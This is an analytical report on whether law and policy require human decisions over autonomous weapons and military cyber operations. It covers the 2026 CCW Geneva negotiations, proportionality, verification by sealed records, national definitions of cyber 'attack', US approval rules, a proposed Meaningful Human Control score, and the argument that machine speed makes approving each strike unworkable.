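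### Whether the law already requires a human decision

The argument that existing law requires a human decision rests mainly on proportionality. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so no formula can determine how much harm to bystanders is acceptable to destroy a radar. Supporters of a treaty conclude that only a person can weigh one against the other. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, shortly before the November conference, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make such assessments.

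Software can do part of a proportionality assessment. It can estimate how many people are near a target, and a commander can set a limit beforehand above which the weapon must not strike. The commander still decides how much harm the military advantage justifies, and the software only checks the estimate against that limit. This works as long as the advantage stays roughly the same. Destroying a radar matters more on the night before an air raid than after the last bomber has returned, so a limit set before the raid would permit too much harm afterward.

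Opponents of new rules hold that the law governs results and responsibility but leaves armed forces free to choose how they make decisions. Everyone at the Geneva talks can accept that humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines, but they draw different conclusions from this principle. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that some states believe this leaves an accountability gap that new rules should close. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient.

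The opponents are only partly right about results. Proportionality depends on what an attacker expected, so a commander who reasonably expected no civilian harm has not broken the rule if a bus arrives without warning and its passengers are hurt. The legal test therefore applies to a judgment made before the attack, and a machine cannot answer for that judgment in court. This supports the view that a person must have judged the attack at some point, but it does not show that the person must judge each target, or do so just before impact. Existing law is easier to read as requiring human judgment than as requiring a person to approve each target.

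Some people object to machines killing humans even if the machines are accurate. Their main legal support is the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people, where no treaty applies, under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, repeated the clause. But lawyers disagree about whether it can ban a weapon by itself, so people who make this objection need a new treaty more than those who argue from proportionality do.

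Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. For remote facial recognition, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act would therefore not require an army aiming a drone with face-matching software to get the two confirmations that police would generally need when using the same software to search for a suspect.

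### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later, in den Bosch presented them to a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and call for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. They also list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The elements are not legally binding, and the group left open whether any later instrument would be.

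The description depends on what a weapon can do. In den Bosch said, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that the words "is capable of" apply to all of it, so a weapon's intended purpose does not matter. A drone that can attack on its own fits the description even if its crew always approves each strike.

He also explained that a weapon falls outside the description only if the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the targets, for instance a particular formation. If they only name a class of target and the system finds the members, the weapon is still autonomous. Directive 3000.09 draws a very similar line between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

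On this reading, the radar-seeking munition is autonomous, and so is the drone that looks for anyone resembling an armed fighter. A drone sent after one enemy officer from a photograph would probably not be autonomous, even though software has to recognise the officer. During the drafting, some states wanted people to have determined the moment of engagement as well as the target. One delegation objected, in another United Nations transcript, that the test is who determines the target. If that delegation is right, the drone that flies on alone after its operator has locked it onto a truck is not an autonomous weapon.

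States have also disagreed over how to word "control and human judgment". The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks, reports that Russia found the term subjective and that the United States said humanitarian law does not require it and states interpret it differently. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

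Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, urged states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". In the agreed word order, "human" is attached only to "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

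The earlier draft was more concrete. GGE on LAWS listed measures that states should take: have a human assess the legal obligations; limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements; prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention; and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. These are the kind of operating limits that an advance authorisation sets, and none would have required a person to approve individual strikes. The American complaint about rigid thresholds therefore has little force against this draft, which let the right amount of control depend on the context. The complaint that nobody knows what "context-appropriate" means is harder to answer.

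Delegations reached consensus partly by deleting text. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". After the September session, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that humans authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of language on predictability, reliability, traceability and legal review after modification. Delegations also deleted the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit, although Brazil considers it part of existing law.

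The ICRC told the same United Nations meeting that the report mostly recalls general principles and lacks operational guidance for those who build and use the weapons. This is a serious weakness in practice because engineers learn less from a requirement for "control and human judgment" than from a requirement that a weapon have a time limit and not choose new targets itself.

### What the governments want

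The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. These rules would forbid the image-matching drone but leave the radar-seeking munition lawful under restrictions. They would also rule out trucks and bridges as targets, because these become military objectives only through their use.

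Campaigners and most pro-treaty governments favour a similar structure of prohibitions and restrictions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that responsibility can be meaningful only if control is meaningful, and that control requires users to have a functional understanding of the weapon. This is close to the tracing condition. Article 36 (2024) doubts that control matters more for humanitarian law than for human rights law, which also governs policing. The September text refers only to armed conflict.

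According to the Lieber Institute, United States delegates argue that the law already demands human judgment where it matters, that commanders and operators remain accountable, and that fixed standards would handicap forces against adversaries who ignore them. In September the American delegation praised the agreed text and asked for more expert work over several years, with voluntary exchanges in which states would share how they apply the law.

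Russia went further at the United Nations meeting, saying that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons have large advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form. A state could then call almost any arrangement human control, so accepting the principle commits Russia to very little.

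China said less, welcoming the report and asking for a next mandate that all could accept. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, it listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can terminate them once they start and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy.

Singapore, which hopes for strong rules, pointed out at the same meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside it. Ukraine is an exception to the usual division between armed and unarmed states. It is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

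### The November conference

Supporters arrived in Geneva with the backing of many states. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution that the ICRC, quoted by Anews, described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, a bare majority of its 128 parties, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule.

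The review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Diplomats told The News International (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026) that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. Delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

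The parties had spent hours that night on a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained afterwards that some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on a Swiss broadcaster, gives the verb as "develop", probably a translation of the same word.

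"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" because governments can work on a text without accepting that it will become a treaty. Still, the new mandate is stronger than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. The expert group may now draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

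Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. Both judgments seem fair. The parties now have a drafting task and a date, but the countries that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028 by the same means.

The supporters have two ways around a veto, both with drawbacks. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September that states explore this option, but by custom such a conference would also seek consensus. Governments could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa wants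 negotiations but warned that moving them elsewhere would split the talks and deepen the divisions.

### What an inspector can and cannot see

Even a binding treaty would be harder to verify than most arms control agreements. An inspector can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that does not. The difference can be a single software setting, which a technician can change after the inspector has left. An inspector also cannot tell from the weapon whether a person approved a particular attack.

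If investigators recover a drone with no radio or cable link, they can prove that no human approved the strike after launch. They cannot prove from this that the weapon selected its own target, because an operator may have chosen the target before launch. A working link shows only that someone could have used it to approve the strike.

The draft elements did little to solve this problem. The GGE on LAWS asked states to investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms and encouraged them to share practices on legal review voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Turkey said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

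The lack of verification strengthens the American point about adversaries who ignore the rules. A government that kept humans in the loop could not easily tell whether a rival bound by the same treaty had done so too. This objection is not decisive, because states accept most of the law of war without inspections, and a rule can still shape training, procurement and exports. The difficulty of verification is a better reason to write rules whose breach leaves evidence than to reject a treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has some advantage here, because investigators can examine recovered software for a function that recognises human beings.

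In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a more direct remedy, a sealed record of each engagement. The control station would store what the operator saw, what the operator did and when. A mathematical function would reduce this file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The state would keep the file secret and deposit only the hash with an international body. If a strike were later disputed, the state could open the file to inspectors, who could recompute the hash to check that nobody had edited the file.

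A sealed record prevents later tampering, but it cannot show that the original entry was true. A program could approve a strike and log the approval as a person's. A state might also record only its lawful strikes, and inspectors would notice the gap only if other evidence revealed an unrecorded attack. Opening a file could expose a sensor's range or a unit's position, so governments would have good reasons, as well as bad ones, to refuse. Even a genuine record might show that an operator pressed "approve" after four seconds, but it would not show what the operator had understood.

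Sealed records may work better for authorisation given in advance than for approval of individual strikes. Before launch, a commander could deposit the code for a mission's permitted area, hours and targets. If investigators later found wreckage ten kilometres outside that area, they could open the file and see that the weapon or its users had broken the limits. It would be much harder to detect from the file that a strike inside the area had hit a civilian truck the software mistook for a military one.

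## What counts as a human decision in a cyber operation

In December 2015 hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) attributes the first attack to human operators who directed the actions, and the second to malware that chose its own actions. On that account, people made far fewer decisions during the second attack.

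A missile strike has a moment of impact, so a rule can require a human decision about that impact. A cyber operation may consist of thousands of automated steps, such as scanning addresses, trying passwords and copying code from one machine to the next, and most of these steps harm nobody. A rule requiring a human decision therefore has to specify which step the decision applies to.

### The order, the network, the intrusion and the effect

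The loosest rule would count the order that starts the operation as a human decision. Someone gives an order in nearly every military operation, so this rule would exclude almost none of them. An order to "disrupt the enemy's supply system" also does not specify which computers will stop working or who else uses them.

Choosing the target network is a more substantial decision, because the person has to find out who owns the network and what depends on it. But this choice does not necessarily confine the damage to the target, because networks connect to other networks. The NotPetya malware, which American prosecutors attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine. It entered through Ukrainian tax software in 2017, then spread by itself and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries, as Nayak and colleagues recount.

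Requiring a human to approve each intrusion would use up attention on the wrong steps, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, infected many computers but damaged only the centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. An official who approved every infection would have approved thousands of nearly harmless steps, with little more than a network address to judge each one by.

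The damaging effect is the step at which code deletes data, stops a machine or opens a circuit breaker. This is the best step for a human decision because someone can ask who will be hurt and whether the military gain justifies the harm. But a rule that covers only damaging effects would miss some serious operations. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign, kept access to some American critical infrastructure for at least five years without a known destructive effect, and its owners could not be sure whether the intruders were spying or preparing to attack.

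A workable rule would therefore require a person to decide which networks the code may enter and, separately, what damage it may do to which systems. Software could carry out the steps in between. If the code has to work where its operators cannot reach it, as Stuxnet did, a person has to authorise any damage before the code is released.

### When a cyber operation is an "attack"

Most duties in the law of armed conflict, including the main precautions in Article 57, apply only to attacks. If a cyber operation is not an attack, the strongest legal basis for requiring human judgment does not apply.

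Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Code is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at its consequences. Rule 92 of the 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by international experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Under this definition, code that makes a turbine shake itself apart is an attack, but code that only copies files is not.

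States disagree about whether a cyber operation counts as an attack if it stops computers from working without physically damaging them. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among the states that require physical damage. France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand and several others hold that disabling a target can be enough, and the ICRC agrees. Most of the Tallinn experts took a position in between, which CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* applies to computer consoles that would never work again. Under that position, the operation counts as an attack because the owner would have to physically replace the consoles.

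In 2019, France's armed forces ministry published one of the fuller national positions, under which even a temporary loss of service is an attack if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. On this reading, an officer who wipes a server that its owner can rebuild overnight has carried out an attack, so the rules on proportionality and precautions apply in full. On Israel's reading, the officer would have only more general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

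The narrow reading fits existing practice, since armies routinely jam radios without calling each instance an attack. It may also lead commanders to switch a system off rather than bomb it, if the rules for switching it off are lighter. But a town has no water whether its pumps are broken or merely disabled. The French condition is the better test because it deals with much of the concern about jamming, since a radio works again without repair once the jamming stops.

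Most governments have not taken a public position. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, count 36 states that had published views on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, 32 of which addressed the law of armed conflict. They describe a second dispute over whether civilian data is an "object". If it is not, deleting a country's pension records might not damage anything the law protects from attack, as long as the computers still run.

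"Attack" here means something different from "armed attack" in the UN Charter, which concerns when a state may use force in self-defence. CCDCOE notes that an operation can be an attack without being an armed attack. The law of armed conflict also applies only once there is an armed conflict, and many cyber operations take place outside one.

### Four cases

A military administrator who patches the military's own server is not carrying out an attack by any definition, because the patch is not directed at an adversary. The decision is whether to install a particular change on a particular machine. AI tools now write patches and send them to a person for review. An essay in The Cipher Brief (2026) treats that review as a dangerous delay, since attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws ever faster, and distinguishes patching an isolated system from choosing targets for lethal strikes. Much of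 that argument depends on the system being isolated. A bad patch on a test server may waste someone's afternoon, but one on the server that dispatches ambulances could kill people. The owner could sensibly make one decision for all the test servers and a separate one for the ambulance server.

Blocking hostile traffic at the edge of one's own network is not an attack either, because the defender only refuses data and damages nothing that belongs to the sender. The human decision is made when someone sets the blocking rule, as with the automated network defence in the first section. Nayak and colleagues looked for publicly disclosed government AI that defends networks without approval for each action, but every tool they found raises alerts and leaves the action to an analyst. Their finding applies only to AI; ordinary firewalls have blocked traffic under standing rules for decades.

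In the third case, the defender wants to stop the traffic at its source by disabling a rented server in another country. This machine belongs to someone else and may host a hundred other customers. Attackers also route traffic through computers they have broken into, so software that strikes back at the apparent source could disable a clinic's computer that was hacked through a weak password. A person therefore needs to approve the specific server and effect, after finding out who owns the server and what else runs on it. If the attackers move to a new server the next day, the old approval should not cover it, because nobody has made those checks on it.

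Outside an armed conflict, the main legal question about the foreign server is whether disabling it violates the other state's sovereignty. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* reports that states have not agreed on the criteria or the threshold for when a remote operation does so. During an armed conflict, wiping the server could be an attack for France but not for Israel, because states disagree about whether causing a loss of function counts as an attack.

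Cutting power to a military base that shares its supply with a hospital is the hardest of the four cases. The substation may be a military objective because it powers the base. If the planners expect patients on ventilators to die, the operation counts as an attack even under the narrowest reading of that term, although the code damages no equipment. They must then ask whether those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether they could cut only the line that feeds the base.

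If the hospital has generators with two days' fuel and the outage will last an hour, the expected harm may be close to zero. On the narrow reading, the operation might then not be an attack, and the specific duty to verify the target would not apply. But the planners have to investigate to learn about the generators, so determining whether the operation is an attack already requires much of the work that the law demands for one.

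The timing of the decision also matters. Hackers may break into the grid's control system months before anyone wants to use the access. An official who approved the outage during the intrusion would be relying on the state of the generators and the importance of the base at that time, and both may have changed before the power is cut. A person should decide on the outage with current information, even if software does everything else.

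### Who approves American operations

The main American rule on who may order military cyber operations, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is secret. President Trump issued it in August 2018. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, it let the Department of Defense and Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, start operations without first getting White House approval. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (2026), says it delegated the defence secretary's authority so that Cyber Command could act with more agility.

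Delegation still leaves the decision to a person, but a different one. A commander at Cyber Command probably knows the target network better than the president's staff do and can act before the target fixes the vulnerability that let the hackers in. The commander is less well placed to judge how a foreign government will react, or whether another agency was secretly using the same network to gather intelligence. The government has not made public how far down the chain of command this authority may pass, so outsiders cannot tell what rank of officer may order an attack that causes a blackout.

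The Biden administration began a review of NSPM-13. The second Trump administration also planned to re-examine it, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, quoting the trade publication Nextgov/FCW. The administration does not appear to have published a successor. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a Pentagon strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI. However, a strategy can change how often commanders use their authority without changing who holds it.

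The White House's public memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) gives more detail about a different programme, in which private companies act against foreign criminal groups under government control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the programme and must review "every cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before a company may act. According to Wiley's alert, this process resembles the one under NSPM-13 in many respects.

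Under this memorandum, the unit of decision is the package. The public text does not limit how many servers or intrusions one package may contain, and a classified annex governs the workflow. Two officials who sign a package covering one server make a fairly specific decision, but if it covers a thousand, they are mostly approving a method for choosing servers.

The memorandum is clearer about effects. The directors may not approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or one that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. They could therefore approve disabling a criminal group's server abroad, but not causing a blackout likely to kill hospital patients. If a company discovers that its activity has gone beyond the approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and notify the government at once.

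Congress learns of military cyber operations afterwards and does not approve them one by one. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An offensive or defensive operation qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- The armed forces intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, or not in publicly acknowledged ones.
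- Officials rate at least one listed risk as medium or high, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or the secretary decides that the matter warrants notice.

The first condition excludes operations against an enemy in an openly acknowledged war, where a blackout may be most likely. A neighbouring section partly fills this gap by requiring notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. That requirement might not cover an operator who logs in with a stolen password and opens the breakers with the power company's own software, because it is unclear whether this involves a "cyber capability" that anyone had reviewed as a weapon. Both sections also exempt covert action, which falls under separate intelligence law.

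The secretary must also brief the committees every quarter on military operations in cyberspace, according to the text on govinfo, which preserves the secretary's authority to conduct them. These reports let Congress question a pattern of operations or cut off money for it, but they cannot stop a particular blackout.

### What the weapons directive leaves out

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explicitly exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", the first item in its list of exclusions. The exemption does not distinguish between attack and defence, or between code that blocks a message and code that shuts down a power station.

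An autonomous cyber weapon therefore does not have to meet the directive's standard for human judgment or pass its senior review. It also does not have to stop or consult an operator when it cannot stay within its limits. The Pentagon may impose similar requirements in classified rules, but the public cannot check whether it does.

The law of armed conflict still applies to cyber attacks, regardless of the directive's exemptions. Title 10 also requires the secretary to send Congress the combined results of the military departments' legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, which implies that the departments conduct such reviews. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they are much less specific than the directive's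 procedures.

The exemption can produce odd results because the directive does cover non-kinetic force when a weapon system applies it. An autonomous drone built to jam a power station's control radio would fall under the directive and have to meet the judgment standard, though it would not need the senior review. Code that shut down the same power station over the internet would not fall under the directive, even though both attacks would cut off electricity to the same hospital.

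There is a good reason to exempt defensive software, since the Pentagon might otherwise have to treat routine firewall changes as changes to a weapon. But this reason does not apply to code designed to damage a foreign power grid. A narrower exemption could cover software that acts only on the military's own networks and leave destructive code under the directive.

### Scoring human control

Nayak and colleagues propose to measure human control over cyber weapons with a single number. Their October 2026 paper covers systems that, within limits set by a state, select their own targets and actions without real-time human approval of each engagement. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average, which it calls the Meaningful Human Control score, or MHC:

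MHC = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

The paper gives Stuxnet the following scores.

| Dimension | What earns a score of 1 | Weight | Stuxnet | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has characterised the system's behaviour across the conditions of use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Predict | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
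| Override | An operator can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
| Audit | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |

The products add up to 0.4395, or about 0.44. To decide whether that is enough, the paper sets a threshold:

MHC* = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

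Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which the paper sets at 15. If π is 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875, and Stuxnet scores well below it. For a target that is certain to be civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98. Volt Typhoon scores highest of the eleven real operations, at 0.66. Only a hypothetical defensive system, with a legal review, a kill switch and logs open to legislators, scores above 0.875, at 0.91.

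The paper calls the weights illustrative. It reports finding no published study that measured how much each dimension should count, and it describes a panel of 8 to 15 experts that could supply weights but has not been convened. The lack of measured weights matters less for the main finding, because at the 0.875 threshold all eleven operations fall short of the required level on all five dimensions and would fail under any choice of weights.

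The scoring is a bigger problem. Where public reports do not cover a dimension, the paper assigns the lower score. This makes it easier to conclude that every operation fails, although the paper describes the rule as a bias against that finding. States keep their cyber operations secret, so a careful legal review that nobody disclosed would count as no review.

Whether the imaginary system passes also depends on the scores. In a check of the method reported in the paper, three instances of a large language model separately scored all twelve cases and gave the system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold. The paper concludes that it is still unclear whether any deployable system could pass. The three instances largely agreed, but copies of one model may share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree.

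The threshold falls as the targets become more likely to be military, a flaw that better weights would not fix. At a π of 0.2, the threshold is 0.42, and Stuxnet passes with an Override score of 0.29, although the formula's reference level for Override is 0.93. The required levels for Understand and Predict also fall with π, so the formula requires less understanding of a weapon aimed at an army. Yet a commander needs to understand the weapon to know that it will hit only the army. The paper acknowledges that the ratio of 15 has no source in law, and it does not explain why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how good an abort button has to be.

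Strong scores can also make up for a weak one in an average. In the paper's example, a system with perfect scores on four dimensions and 0.60 on Override scores 0.88 overall and passes. None of the five dimensions measures whether a person decided on the damaging effect, so an operation could score well because someone could stop it, even if nobody specifically approved the blackout it caused.

The dimensions would be more useful as a checklist, with a minimum for each and a separate question about who approved the effect. Nayak and colleagues already say that a system must meet a minimum on each dimension as well as on the total. If regulators enforced the minimum for each dimension, they would not need the weights.

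## The argument that machine speed makes individual approval unworkable

A rule that a person must approve each strike or cyber action works only if the person can answer in time. One of the fullest arguments that people increasingly cannot is the essay that The Cipher Brief published in May 2026, the same one that called human review of patches a dangerous delay. Its argument has five steps:

1. Opponents will let machines act without human approval.
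2. Approval takes time, so a side that requires it acts more slowly.
3. The lost time decides the contest.
4. A person who cannot verify the machine's work adds no safety by approving it.
5. A rule that requires approval for every action therefore brings defeat without protecting anyone.

The essay is more cautious than this outline. It says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed, and it argues that people should keep making most decisions in planning, intelligence and logistics. It rejects both full autonomy and full human control, and objects only to a blanket rule. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the text agreed in Geneva contains such a rule, so the argument applies mainly to those who want a human decision on every target, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

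The first three premises also have to hold for the same kind of operation. If opponents skip approval in cyber attacks, that is little evidence of how quickly an air force must approve its bombing targets.

The evidence that opponents will skip human approval is stronger for cyber operations than for weapons. NotPetya spread from network to network without anyone approving each step. For weapons, people often assert the claim without evidence. A photo caption in Task & Purpose, an American military news site, says that China and Russia have "no qualms" about skipping approval. But Russia's stated position in Geneva is that each state should choose its own form of human control, which would let Russia keep approval or drop it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an article on the war in Ukraine, reports that full autonomy is still rare there and that most systems have an operator in or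 on the loop.

For some weapons, the opponent's policy hardly matters. A missile in flight needs no human approval to continue, and the ship it is heading for has to stop it whether or not the missile's owner uses AI.

### Latency and throughput

Human approval can be too slow because of latency, the time from a machine's proposal to the human's answer, or because of throughput, the number of decisions a given staff can make in a given time. Doubling the number of reviewers lets a unit handle twice as many targets, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to judge each one.

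Ships have limited time to respond to incoming missiles. Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence. ARI, a policy group that wants Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons, lists it with the Aegis and Patriot air defences among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

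If a missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and a ship's radar first detects it 6 kilometres away, it will hit in 20 seconds. The radar needs some of that time to confirm what it has found, and the gun has to destroy the missile far enough away that the wreckage misses the ship. The operator might have less than ten seconds to decide. If the missile flies three times as fast, it arrives in under seven seconds, and a bigger crew would not give anyone more time.

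The machine-speed argument is convincing here. Requiring approval for each shot could lead to the loss of the ship, and the person giving approval could check very little. The risk of letting the gun fire by itself is also fairly easy to limit, because few harmless objects approach a warship that fast and the commander decides when to switch the gun to automatic. Even ARI, which proposes a minimum time for human decisions before autonomous lethal engagements, exempts time-critical defences.

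Ukraine's Octopus drone intercepts Russian drones without human approval for each interception. An operator may have time to decide on one attack drone but may not when a hundred arrive together, and a country under attack every night may not have enough operators to approve each interception.

### A thousand targets a day

A long list of bombing targets mostly presents a throughput problem. A simple formula gives the labour that approval requires:

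reviewer-hours = decisions × time per review

Reports on the American campaign against Iran in 2026 often mention about 1,000 targets a day. Reviewing that many at 20 seconds each takes 5.6 hours, less than one person's eight-hour shift. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The table also shows the labour needed for 340 and 5,000 targets a day.

| Targets a day | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
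|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 1.9 hours | 28 hours | 170 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 83 hours | 500 hours |
| 5,000 | 28 hours | 417 hours | 2,500 hours |

The cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 staff, according to C4ISRNET, a military technology news site. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment that an army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, matched that cell's performance in exercises with about 20 people. If all 20 spent eight hours a day only reviewing targets, and there were 1,000 targets a day, each target would get just under ten minutes. With 63 reviewers, each target would get half an hour, and the cell would still be far smaller than the one in 2003.

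The formula makes review look easier than it is. Targets arrive in bursts, and a reviewer needs training and access to the intelligence behind each one. Adding analysts does not help if the rules reserve approval for one commander. A commander who spent 12 hours a day approving 1,000 strikes would have 43 seconds for each, and so would have to delegate some decisions to lower-ranking officers.

Future demand may also be much higher. C4ISRNET quotes a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, which describes the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Reviewing each for half an hour would require 500 reviewers at a time, or 1,500 over three shifts. Some of those decisions may need much less scrutiny than a strike, but an army that wanted to review them all carefully would need close to the old staff of 2,000.

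The figure of 1,000 targets a day has a weak basis because it is one person's estimate, not an official count. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said on 18 March in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* (2026) that the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* repeated the figure.

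Identifying a potential target is a separate step from deciding to strike it. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told a reporter it uses AI to generate "points of interest", a term that covers everything before a decision to target. GZERO Media (2026) cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Those figures measure the software's capacity, not the number of strikes officers approved.

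Official counts of American strikes are much lower, except for the first day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the opening attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets, or about 460 a day. By 6 April, the 38th day, the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had passed 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

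PBS's *Hesgeth says more than 15,000 enemy targets have been hit* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a higher total of more than 15,000 targets hit by 13 March. That is more than 1,000 a day, but it appears to combine American and Israeli strikes. At the American average of 340 a day, a half-hour review of each target would occupy 22 people.

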